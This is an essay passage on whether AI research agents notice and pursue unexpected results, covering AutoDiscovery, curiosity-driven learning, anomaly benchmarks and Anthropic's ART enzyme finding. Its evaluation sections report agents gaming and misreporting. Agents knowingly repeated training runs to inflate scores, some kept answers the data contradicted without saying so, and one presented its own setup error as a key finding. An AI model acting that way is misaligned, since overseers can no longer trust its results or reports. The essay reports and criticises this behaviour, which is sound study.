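After: Beta(1 + *k*₀ + *k*₁, 1 + (*n* − *k*₀) + (*n* − *k*₁))

A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, here the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. More answers make the curve narrower. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, in a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

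Surprise = ∫ *p*(θ after) × ln[*p*(θ after) / *p*(θ before)] dθ

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. The belief moves from Beta(9, 3), with an average of 0.75, to Beta(10, 12), with an average of about 0.45, and the surprise is about 2.43. AutoDiscovery counts this as a surprising finding because the average has crossed 0.5, which means the model now favors "false". If the model had answered "true" 4 times afterwards, the average would have fallen only to 0.59 and the result would not have counted.

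The second formula keeps the earlier answers because a language model's new answers tend not to reflect them. In one check, GPT-4o's average belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. When the researchers gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, which is close to neutral. Combining the old and new answers gave 0.74.

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on those above it. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each a score:

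Score = (surprises in the branch / visits to the branch) + *C* × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours exploitation, or further work on branches that have already produced surprises. The second favours exploration of branches that the system has hardly tried, and the constant *C* sets the balance between the two. If *C* is 1 and the parent has 44 visits, a branch with 20 surprises in 40 visits scores about 0.94, while one with a single surprise in 4 visits scores about 1.63, so the system tries the less-visited branch next. AutoDiscovery can therefore follow a surprise without giving up everything else, which KEKADA had no way to do.

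Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5–29% more surprising results than rival search methods that used the same model and reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. That advantage may not last as models improve. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, a simpler search that always extended the best branch did equally well. In February 2026 they simplified the reward, which now depends on how far the average belief moves.

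### Surprising and important

A specialist may already know a result that surprises a language model. To check, Agarwal and colleagues used the online platform Prolific to recruit people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, and had three of them rate each hypothesis. About two-thirds of the findings also surprised these raters. The raters were not necessarily experts on the dataset, and they typically spent about 20 minutes on a set of 20 hypotheses.

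The researchers also ran the search with three simpler rewards, asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table shows the average human ratings, from 0 to 1, of what each search found.

| Reward for the search | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
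| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise, which measures a change in the model's answers, was by far the best way to find results that surprised people, and worked much better than asking the model for its opinion. But the surprising findings were no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possibility is that the raters judged usefulness well enough and surprise doesn't predict it. To support the use of surprise, the researchers cite a 2023 study by Shi and Evans, which found that papers with unlikely combinations of content tend to have more impact. However, authors and reviewers had already screened those papers, whereas AutoDiscovery's hypotheses had not been screened in this way.

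Surprises are also easy to produce. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that ran simple statistical tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. After removing duplicates, they had an average of 109 results that surprised the language model, most of them shallow.

Many of AutoDiscovery's surprises repeated earlier findings. The original system judged every hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs, without updating them as findings came in, so a finding that followed from an earlier one could also count as a surprise. When Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Human experts, judging smaller samples, thought earlier findings had already substantially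 implied 30% of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

Changing the reward to account for earlier findings did not change how many real surprises the search produced. The search improved by about 31% only when the team also made it discard near-duplicates, skip hypotheses that earlier results had made likely or unlikely, and prioritize ones unlike any it had tried. The team warns that this could suppress ideas that deserve a second look. Such a filter might have classed Lewis Thomas's return to the floppy-eared rabbits, years after he had failed to explain them, as a repeat.

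A measure based on changes of belief also fails if the model doesn't change its answers when it should. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of an agent built on a small Google model. In roughly a quarter of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. A system that rewarded only belief change would have scored such evidence as unsurprising.

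Yu and colleagues also point out that a change of belief is not always progress. Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a list of conflicts and unexplained observations alongside its beliefs, and uses both to choose what to investigate. On a test in which agents had to discover how fast an enzyme reaction runs, this raised accuracy by up to 21% over the best rival method. An unexplained observation is arguably a better guide to importance than a surprise, because it stays on the list after the surprise has faded. Better prediction does not guarantee insight, however. In *EurekaBench*, the strongest agents came close to human scientists at predicting results but fell far short of them at drawing scientific insights from those results.

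### Curiosity and the noisy television

Researchers in reinforcement learning had faced a similar problem decades earlier. They wanted agents to explore places where the task offered no reward, such as the far end of a maze. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. The agent would then seek out whatever it could not yet predict and move on once it had learned to predict it.

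A curious agent can be attracted indefinitely to something that never becomes predictable. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives the examples of a coin flip and a television showing white noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem, which began as a thought experiment. The researchers had not seen the problem in video games, so they put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random. They concluded that randomness could be a real obstacle to this kind of learning.

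*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a setting where the attraction of randomness is easy to calculate. An agent moves around a grid of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid, each square's pattern is fixed, and in the other half it is random on every visit. The agent's best guess for a random pattern is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. Its error on the fixed patterns falls towards zero as it learns them. An agent rewarded for error would therefore receive less and less reward in the fixed half, but would keep receiving about 7.07 per visit in the random half.

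The first remedy also dates from 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). It rewards the agent for reducing its prediction errors, so pure noise soon stops producing rewards. Estimating that improvement can be difficult in practice, and researchers are still working on it. A different approach ignores whatever the agent cannot affect, but this fails if the noise comes from a television and the agent has the remote control. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) presents a method meant to separate the part of each outcome that was pure chance from the part the agent could have learned to predict.

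In a laboratory, a loose cable or a contaminated reagent could keep producing surprising results, so an agent rewarded for surprise might keep returning to its least reliable instrument. AutoDiscovery has a similar weakness, because a small or messy dataset can contradict a reasonable hypothesis by chance. More of its surprises came from hypotheses that the model expected to be true but the data failed to support than from hypotheses that it expected to be false but the data supported. Human checkers found that about 98% of a sample of its tests were valid and correctly carried out, but they did not repeat the tests on new data.

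Ignoring everything unpredictable would also be a mistake. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* notes that prediction errors can come from missing information as well as from randomness, and the size of an error doesn't show which cause produced it. An agent that had learned to ignore erratic readings would have dismissed the effect of daylight on Kelner's and Dulbecco's plates as noise. To tell the two causes apart, it would have to vary something that nobody had thought relevant, which takes time and usually finds nothing.

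According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), most current AI research agents lack even this kind of curiosity. The paper argues that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it works, choose actions for what it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns. An agent studying a new material might generate many varied hypotheses and test them in any order, whereas a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

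Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and its definition of curiosity comes from his own research, so other researchers may reasonably use the word more loosely. The conditions are still useful because people can test for them, for instance by clearing an agent's working context and checking whether its predictions remain accurate. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions can improve as evidence accumulates in its prompt, but the improvement is lost when the prompt is cleared unless something else stores it. For fully open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth condition, that the agent chooses what to investigate. They think AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting it, although people still choose its datasets.

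### Can a program be serendipitous?

Pek van Andel, who collected examples of serendipity, thought a computer could never be serendipitous by itself. He wrote that if someone can plan or program serendipity, "it cannot be called serendipity anymore". In his view, a program can at most alert a person that something unforeseen has happened, and the person must then work out what it means.

Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*, agree that nobody can guarantee a serendipitous discovery, but point out that this is equally true of people. They propose judging a system by its *potential* for serendipity, which depends on whether it can do six things:

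- *Perception*: take in events that it does not fully control.
- *Attention*: pick out some details of an event for further processing.
- *Interest*: judge that the event matters enough to change focus.
- *Explanation*: build a model that predicts the event.
- *Bridge*: connect the explanation to a problem that it solves, which may be a new one.
- *Valuation*: judge whether the result is worth having.

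The bridge is the most demanding of the six criteria. Corneli and colleagues cite Eugene Semmer, who observed the effects of *Penicillium* almost 60 years before Fleming and offered a brief explanation, but did not connect them to the treatment of disease. By these criteria, a pocket calculator has only limited perception. DAYDREAMER, an early program that invented stories by loosening the rules of ordinary planning, meets all six at least partly. In one story, its main character wants to meet a film star and has a car accident. While exchanging telephone numbers with the other driver, the character realises that causing an accident would be a way to meet someone.

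These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, on a scale of "yes", "some" and "no". They gave up an attempt to measure serendipity potential numerically, and they call it speculation that such potential would lead to more or better discoveries. Some of their evidence is discouraging. A mathematics program called HR generated conjectures and looked for counterexamples, and a later version checked whether each new counterexample also disproved an older conjecture. A systematic search never produced such a case in tens of thousands of steps. A random search produced a handful, but none of the disproved conjectures was interesting.

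A descendant of HR could reject anomalies. It consisted of several agents that exchanged conjectures, one of which was that no animal both produces milk and lays eggs. When another agent offered the platypus as a counterexample, the first calculated that accepting it would contradict 11% of its conjectures, and proposed that the platypus was not an animal. The second agent agreed, because the platypus would have contradicted 31% of its own conjectures. When the agents discussed whether every even number is the sum of two primes, they accepted the number 2 as an exception because it contradicted none of their other conjectures. The more conjectures an anomaly contradicted, the more likely the agents were to discard it, so they rejected the counterexample from which they could have learned the most. Kuhn's scientists also resist anomalies, but they can eventually revise the theory.

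Van Andel's objection seems too strong. Fleming discovered penicillin by accident even though he made a habit of checking old plates. A programmer can likewise write a rule for responding to surprises without knowing what the surprises will be. KEKADA is a poor example of this, since its programmers knew the answers in advance, but nobody knew which of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses would fail. If Simon was right that a prepared mind is largely a set of expectations, it doesn't matter that a program's expectations came from its training or its programmers, since scientists get most of theirs from teachers and textbooks.

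The objection is more persuasive when applied to the kinds of surprise these programs can detect. KEKADA compares each result with a range set in advance, and AutoDiscovery registers a surprise only in the answer to a question it has just generated. Neither can react to an oddity that no prediction covered, which is what Merton meant by an unanticipated by-product. Thomas never wrote down a prediction that his rabbits' ears would stay upright, but he knew at once that floppy ears were strange. A language model may well encode similar unstated expectations, but the programs described here do not test whether an agent would act on them while working on another task.

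## Controlled tests of how AI agents treat unexpected results

KEKADA and AutoDiscovery follow surprises because their programmers built them to. Most current AI research agents have no such rule, so what they do with an odd result depends largely on the base model. Several evaluations published in 2026 measure how agents respond to such results. Their designers usually knew which conclusion the evidence supported, so they could count how often an agent ignored the evidence.

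### Evidence gathered and then ignored

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in simulated environments covering eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, follow a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the ions in a small sample, require the agent to form and test hypotheses. The agents used three base models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5), each with two common scaffolds.

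To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace, the record of a run. The labels marked where an agent proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence or changed its mind, and which steps depended on which. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and continued without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it. Agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in just 7% of traces.

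The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored any evidence, so it can include a run that used nine results and ignored one. Ignoring a result can also be sensible, and Dunbar's immunologists ignored some surprises early in a project. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where an agent may have little to revise. But it was still 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks, which an agent can solve reliably only by weighing evidence. These figures also depend on how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when an agent used evidence, including in its own runs.

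Ríos-García and colleagues then estimated what determined success. The base model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They compared only two scaffolds, so a very different design might matter more. However, giving agents the opening steps of a successful run did not help with the hypothesis-driven tasks. Agents improved on those tasks only when they received nearly the whole solution.

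If the base model matters most, the results may already be out of date. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and much stronger models have followed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November. Better models may not reason differently, though. The three models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested varied widely in ability, but their reasoning had a similar structure.

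### Planted false results

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents would question a false result. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises in which an agent proposes a subtopic, designs a study and receives the result that the paper reported. The agent can then repeat the study, move to another subtopic or draw a conclusion. Sometimes the exercise instead returns a plausible false result that contradicts the paper. Cui counted a false result as spotted if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

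For comparison, Cui showed the models the same false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. During the exercises, the share of false results they spotted could fall even lower. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling" and suggests that agents become so occupied with making progress and keeping a coherent story that they stop checking what they are told.

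The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one figure counts judgements and the other counts actions. An agent might doubt a result and still move on. The agents also asked for repeats far less often when the result was genuine. If an agent asked to repeat the study after 30 of 100 false results and 1 of 100 genuine ones, it would have missed most of the false results. But it could clearly tell the two kinds apart to some extent, since a coin toss would have flagged half of each. Its failure to ask for more repeats would then reflect reluctance to act on its doubts more than an inability to form them.

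Asking for a repeat is also the right response to a genuine anomaly, so *InquiTree* tests a habit needed for accidental discovery. But all the planted results were false, so the exercises cannot show what an agent would do with a strange result that recurred on every repeat, as the floppy ears of Thomas's rabbits did.

The models Cui tested were all released in 2025. All but one did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that they relied partly on memorized literature. An agent that has memorized the answer may be able to give it without using the data.

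### Reversed data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how much agents rely on memory by changing the data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells from an existing benchmark. Each question, such as which type of cell has the highest average activity of a certain gene, can be answered with a simple statistic. They then altered the data so that the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to a different answer, and recomputed the statistic on every version to confirm that the change had worked. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells, altered the agents' answers no more often than running the agents again did.

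Agents based on three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly with data and 83% without it. When the data pointed to a different answer, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the original answer. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Every agent had to state whether the data supported its answer, and only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support. The agents often seem to have noticed a problem but mentioned it only when asked.

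Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". In one run, they had deleted the gene that was the correct answer from the dataset. The agent remarked that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

To test whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data, but what they knew about the genes had probably stopped them from accepting the result.

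Kuhn's account left open whether training on accepted science would make a model better or worse at handling anomalies. This experiment is direct evidence that it can make a model worse. It is less informative about any benefit, because an agent that sees only codes cannot know that a result is strange. An agent that follows reversed data without comment has missed the anomaly as completely as one that ignores the data. The best response would be to give the answer the data support and point out that it contradicts accepted biology. Zhang and Li's main measure gives credit for following the data, whether or not the agent points out the contradiction.

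### Graders that favour the expected answer

Zhang and Li also tested the graders. They left the benchmark's answer key unchanged and compared runs that had followed the reversed data with runs that had not. In a random pair with one run of each kind, the run that followed the data had only about an 11% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half. The figures were similar, at 12% and 10%, for two language model graders that read a condensed record of each analysis but had the same answer key.

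The graders did not know that someone had changed the data, but the same problem arises without tampering whenever a dataset contains something that the question's writer did not know about. Zhang and Li originally found 22 questions that a simple statistic could settle, but had to discard four because the benchmark's own data did not support its official answer. An agent that analysed those data correctly would have lost marks.

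Scoring of this kind can hide differences between agents. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all the original questions correctly but followed reversed data in only 52% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 87% on the original questions and followed reversed data in 72% of runs. Someone who chose between them by accuracy would pick Sonnet 5, which followed the reversed data less often. Developers who selected or trained models on such scores could make the problem worse, because an agent gains nothing by reporting that the data contradict the expected answer and can lose marks by basing its answer on the data.

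Two repairs partly worked. When Zhang and Li let agents answer that the data were insufficient, the credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half. This did not help with reversed data, which do support an answer. Telling the language-model graders to judge whether the answer followed from the data did help with those. A run that followed the data then had a better than 70% chance of outscoring one that did not. But both repairs concern evidence about the question the agent was asked, so an agent that spotted something remarkable about a different gene would still get no credit for it.

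### Explaining an anomaly that someone else found

*EurekaBench* comes closer to real discovery because its problems are only partly solved. Each of its 26 problems from six fields begins with an observation that challenged experts' understanding. In one, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor, and the agent has to find out why. The agent can run experiments in a simulator before submitting a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

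The benchmark scores the predictions against data the agent has not seen. Two language models score insight by answering 306 yes-or-no questions, written with experts, about what a good explanation should establish. They also check whether the explanation violates basic scientific constraints. The table gives the results for five of the seven models tested and for the best explanations human scientists have found so far.

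| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insight | Problems with a constraint violated, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra came close to the human reference on prediction but scored less than half as high on insight. Claude Fable 5.1 predicted as well as GPT-6 Astra and scored 13 points higher on insight, so an agent's prediction score is a poor guide to the quality of its explanation.

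The comparison with people is uneven. Agents had four hours and one graphics processor for each problem, while the human reference is the accumulated work of researchers in the field. Many of the questions also came from insights in that human work, and an agent that discovered something else got credit only if its discovery answered one of those questions.

The scoring was generous to the agents in one respect, because the graders could run their own experiments to work out what followed from an explanation. When the graders had no simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so much of the insight credited to the agent depended on the grader's further work. A fusion expert who reviewed the agent's work on one reactor problem judged it closer to that of a master's student than that of a researcher.

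The experts' reading of the experiment logs is more informative about anomalies than the scores are. In the same reactor problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be an artefact of the simulation but did not change the relevant setting to check. GPT-6 Astra saw how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density but did not explore whether a different kind of turbulence could improve the reactor. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often agents fail to pursue what they notice.

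The instructions accounted for part of the shortfall. On two problems, the researchers told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should be useful for future exploration as well as accurate, and insight added 10.0 and 7.9 percentage points more to its overall score. When they gave it the insight questions, the gains were 32.5 and 15.8 points, so the agent could evidently do more than it did by default. But nobody knows the questions in advance of a serendipitous discovery. Every *EurekaBench* task also begins by describing the anomaly, which a human scientist has already noticed.

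### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the marking criteria. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

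One failure in that round shows how an agent can overinterpret an odd result. In a pilot experiment evaluating other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A scientist would normally suspect the method first, and here the low limit was enough to explain the failures.

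GPT-6 Astra and Cui's agents relied too much on their experiments, whereas Zhang and Li's agents often relied too little on their data. One explanation for all three results is that agents rely on memory when they can recall an answer and on the experiment when they can't. The result with coded gene names also supports this explanation. A prepared mind has the harder task of comparing what it remembers with what the experiment shows and investigating any disagreement.

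### Whether better models will fix this

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough, because the problems come from how developers train and use these systems. Two of the researchers also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, and the argument relies on that study's figures, so the two papers are not independent. Bisht and colleagues limit their claim to the natural sciences and accept that autonomous discovery is more feasible in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

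They give four reasons. Researchers who use AI tend to choose problems that are easy to measure. The published literature omits failed experiments and the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in the laboratory. Training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. Most benchmarks test single predictions, with no feedback from physical experiments.

The gap in the literature matters most for anomalies. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They also think a statistical model would probably have discarded the diffraction pattern Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which had a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. But many of Shechtman's colleagues also rejected the finding, so the example is weak evidence of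 a difference between machines and people.

Another of their examples suggests the problem may be fixable. In a 2016 study, a machine-learning model trained partly on unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. If missing data are the cause, laboratories could supply some by keeping and sharing records of failed experiments.

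Bisht and colleagues also tested how much models' ideas overlap. They gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. By their measure, ten hypotheses for the materials papers amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten different models. The biology figures were 2.6 and 3.1. If millions of copies of one model would overlook the same results, a mixture of today's models might not do much better. But the experiment didn't include scientists, who might also have had similar ideas if ten of them were given the same paper. It also tested only what models propose, and they might differ more in what they notice.

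However, there is good evidence that AI models are improving. In *EurekaBench*, insight scores rose from 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, while predictive accuracy rose by less than five points. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research and development (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

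Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test, in which agents had to invent a method for training language models. The best result achieved 15% of the gains from a recent method developed by human researchers. The two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. A curious researcher would have investigated the cause of the variation, but the agents used it to raise their scores. Even so, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast.

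Bisht and colleagues are probably wrong to call the shortcomings inherent, if that means that models trained in roughly the current way can't improve. The *EurekaBench* scores suggest that such models can, at least at explaining an anomaly. But general improvement might not help agents accept evidence that contradicts what they have learned. In Zhang and Li's study, the more capable Claude models followed reversed data less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A model that has learned more can recall more answers that conflict with the data. The study included only six agents, so the pattern could be chance and needs testing on more models.

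### An anomaly that nobody asked about

These evaluations mostly test whether an agent can use evidence, explain an anomaly or revise a belief. They barely test whether it would notice something odd but unrelated to its task and choose to pursue it.

| Evaluation | Where the agent meets the unexpected result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | In evidence it gathers for its task | Solving the task; a separate analysis checks for use of evidence |
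| Cui | In the result of a study it has just designed | Asking to repeat the study |
| Zhang and Li | In the data that settle the question | Giving the answer the data support |
| *EurekaBench* | In the task description | Explaining it |
| Hong | Wherever one happens to arise in the work | Meeting an employee's standard |

A test of the missing ability would need a task with a clear goal and an anomaly irrelevant to that goal. For example, researchers could ask an agent to use a simulated laboratory to find the bacterial strain that makes the most of some chemical. The simulator would also record how neighbouring cultures grow, although the task description would not mention them. One strain would produce little of the chemical but would make its neighbours grow twice as fast. The researchers should invent this effect for the test, so that no agent could remember it from the literature.

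The researchers would prepare three versions of the laboratory. In one, the effect is real. In another, a faulty sensor produces the same readings, and in the third, nothing unusual happens. They could confirm each version with a statistic chosen in advance, as Zhang and Li did. The agent would have enough time to investigate, but investigating would leave less time for its assigned goal.

Scoring each step separately would show where agents fail. For the encounter, the researchers can check the log to see whether the agent opened the growth records. The agent has noticed the effect if it mentions it in its notes or report, and has pursued it if it runs an experiment that could tell a real effect from a broken sensor. The version with nothing unusual would give the false alarm rate. The researchers should also report how much of the chemical each agent produced, since an agent that chased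 every odd reading would be of little use.

A second group of agents would receive the same records and be asked directly whether anything in them looked strange. If 80 of 100 agents found the effect when asked but only 10 mentioned it unprompted, the agents would have the necessary knowledge but not be applying it. If few found it even when asked, they would need better knowledge or better analysis. Human scientists should do both versions under the same time limit, because people absorbed in a task also miss things.

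The same design would suit research on AI itself. An agent could be asked to make a small language model train faster, while the model's saved answers showed a strange change in behaviour that had no effect on speed. This would resemble how Betley found emergent misalignment. Most tasks should contain no anomaly, or agents might learn to search for one only because they recognised the test.

Test designers can only plant anomalies they have thought of. An agent might ignore a planted anomaly and investigate a real oddity in the simulator that the designers had never noticed. An expert would then have to judge whether the agent had wasted its time, and might not know for years.

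## What AI systems and automated laboratories have found without being asked

Tests with planted anomalies show what agents miss, but not what they find in real research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The evidence on that comes from a few reported discoveries. Assessing each one requires knowing what people told the system to look for, what it found, who saw that the finding mattered, and whether anyone has confirmed it. A finding that fulfils the instructions is a directed discovery, however impressive. If a person had to pick the finding out of the system's output, the system produced it but did not recognize its importance. An unconfirmed finding may turn out to be a mistake.

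### A CRISPR-like system in viral DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents had found an unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, so the comparison attracted a lot of interest.

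The search started from a single prompt for Claude to look through a large body of DNA for new reverse transcriptases worth attention, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026). Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biotechnologists already use several of them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents, working for 21 hours, gathered some 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 for people to read.

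One agent was examining the raw sequence beside an unusual phage enzyme when it noticed evenly spaced repeats. It called the DNA "spectacular" and said it could see the repeats "by eye". It then compared the system with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the finding for human review. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The system has an enzyme that earlier studies had already identified, a partner gene, and a long array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

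*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains how the Claude agents' search differs from an ordinary database search. Biologists usually write a program that finds relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen in advance. The program cannot detect an anomaly outside those features, so an expert has to look through the results by eye, and there are now far too many sequences for that. According to MIT News, Feng Zhang's team at MIT searched for new programmable systems by starting from a chosen feature, the part of a CRISPR protein that binds its RNA guide. Anthropic says nobody had told the Claude agents to look for repeats.

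Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's behaviour to signals inside the underlying model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agent noticed the array because of what the model had learned, much as a scientist with a prepared mind would. But biologists have valued odd repeats since CRISPR, so a model trained on their papers would probably have learned that repeats matter. The case is weaker evidence that an agent would notice an oddity whose importance no paper had explained.

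Strictly speaking, ART was not a serendipitous discovery. Anthropic asked for interesting new systems built around reverse transcriptases, and the agents found one. Only the array was unforeseen. The broad instruction helped, because an agent told to find something interesting can investigate an oddity without neglecting its task. The discovery would have been much closer to Merton's idea of serendipity if Anthropic had told the agents to measure how fast each enzyme copies RNA and one had stopped to report the repeats.

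### Who found it first, and with how much help

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research had already described the same patterns. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that he had worked on the system for four years (*Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had also used Claude extensively, and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private account.

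Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying him. He thinks it more likely that people brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

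If the agents reached the finding independently, the dispute matters for assigning credit but not for judging what agents can do. Dicke's group would have found the microwave background without Penzias and Wilson, and nobody thinks less of the group's ability to recognise it. If Mestre's notes had entered the training data, the agent might have remembered the pattern, and the case would be poor evidence that it could notice one itself. The transcripts show the agent examining the DNA directly, but it could have done so while also drawing on something in its training data. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his work with Claude. Success would rule out a leak, though failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

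The argument about human guidance is harder to settle. Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the result a major advance because the AI had worked mostly on its own. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

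Those biologists had chosen where to look. As Yoon and colleagues explain, reverse transcriptases in bacteria often come with a partner protein and with RNA that does not code for protein, so the DNA next to these enzymes was a promising place to search. That choice raised the odds of a discovery. But a supervisor who gives a doctoral student a promising topic also raises the odds, and the student can still be the one who notices the anomaly.

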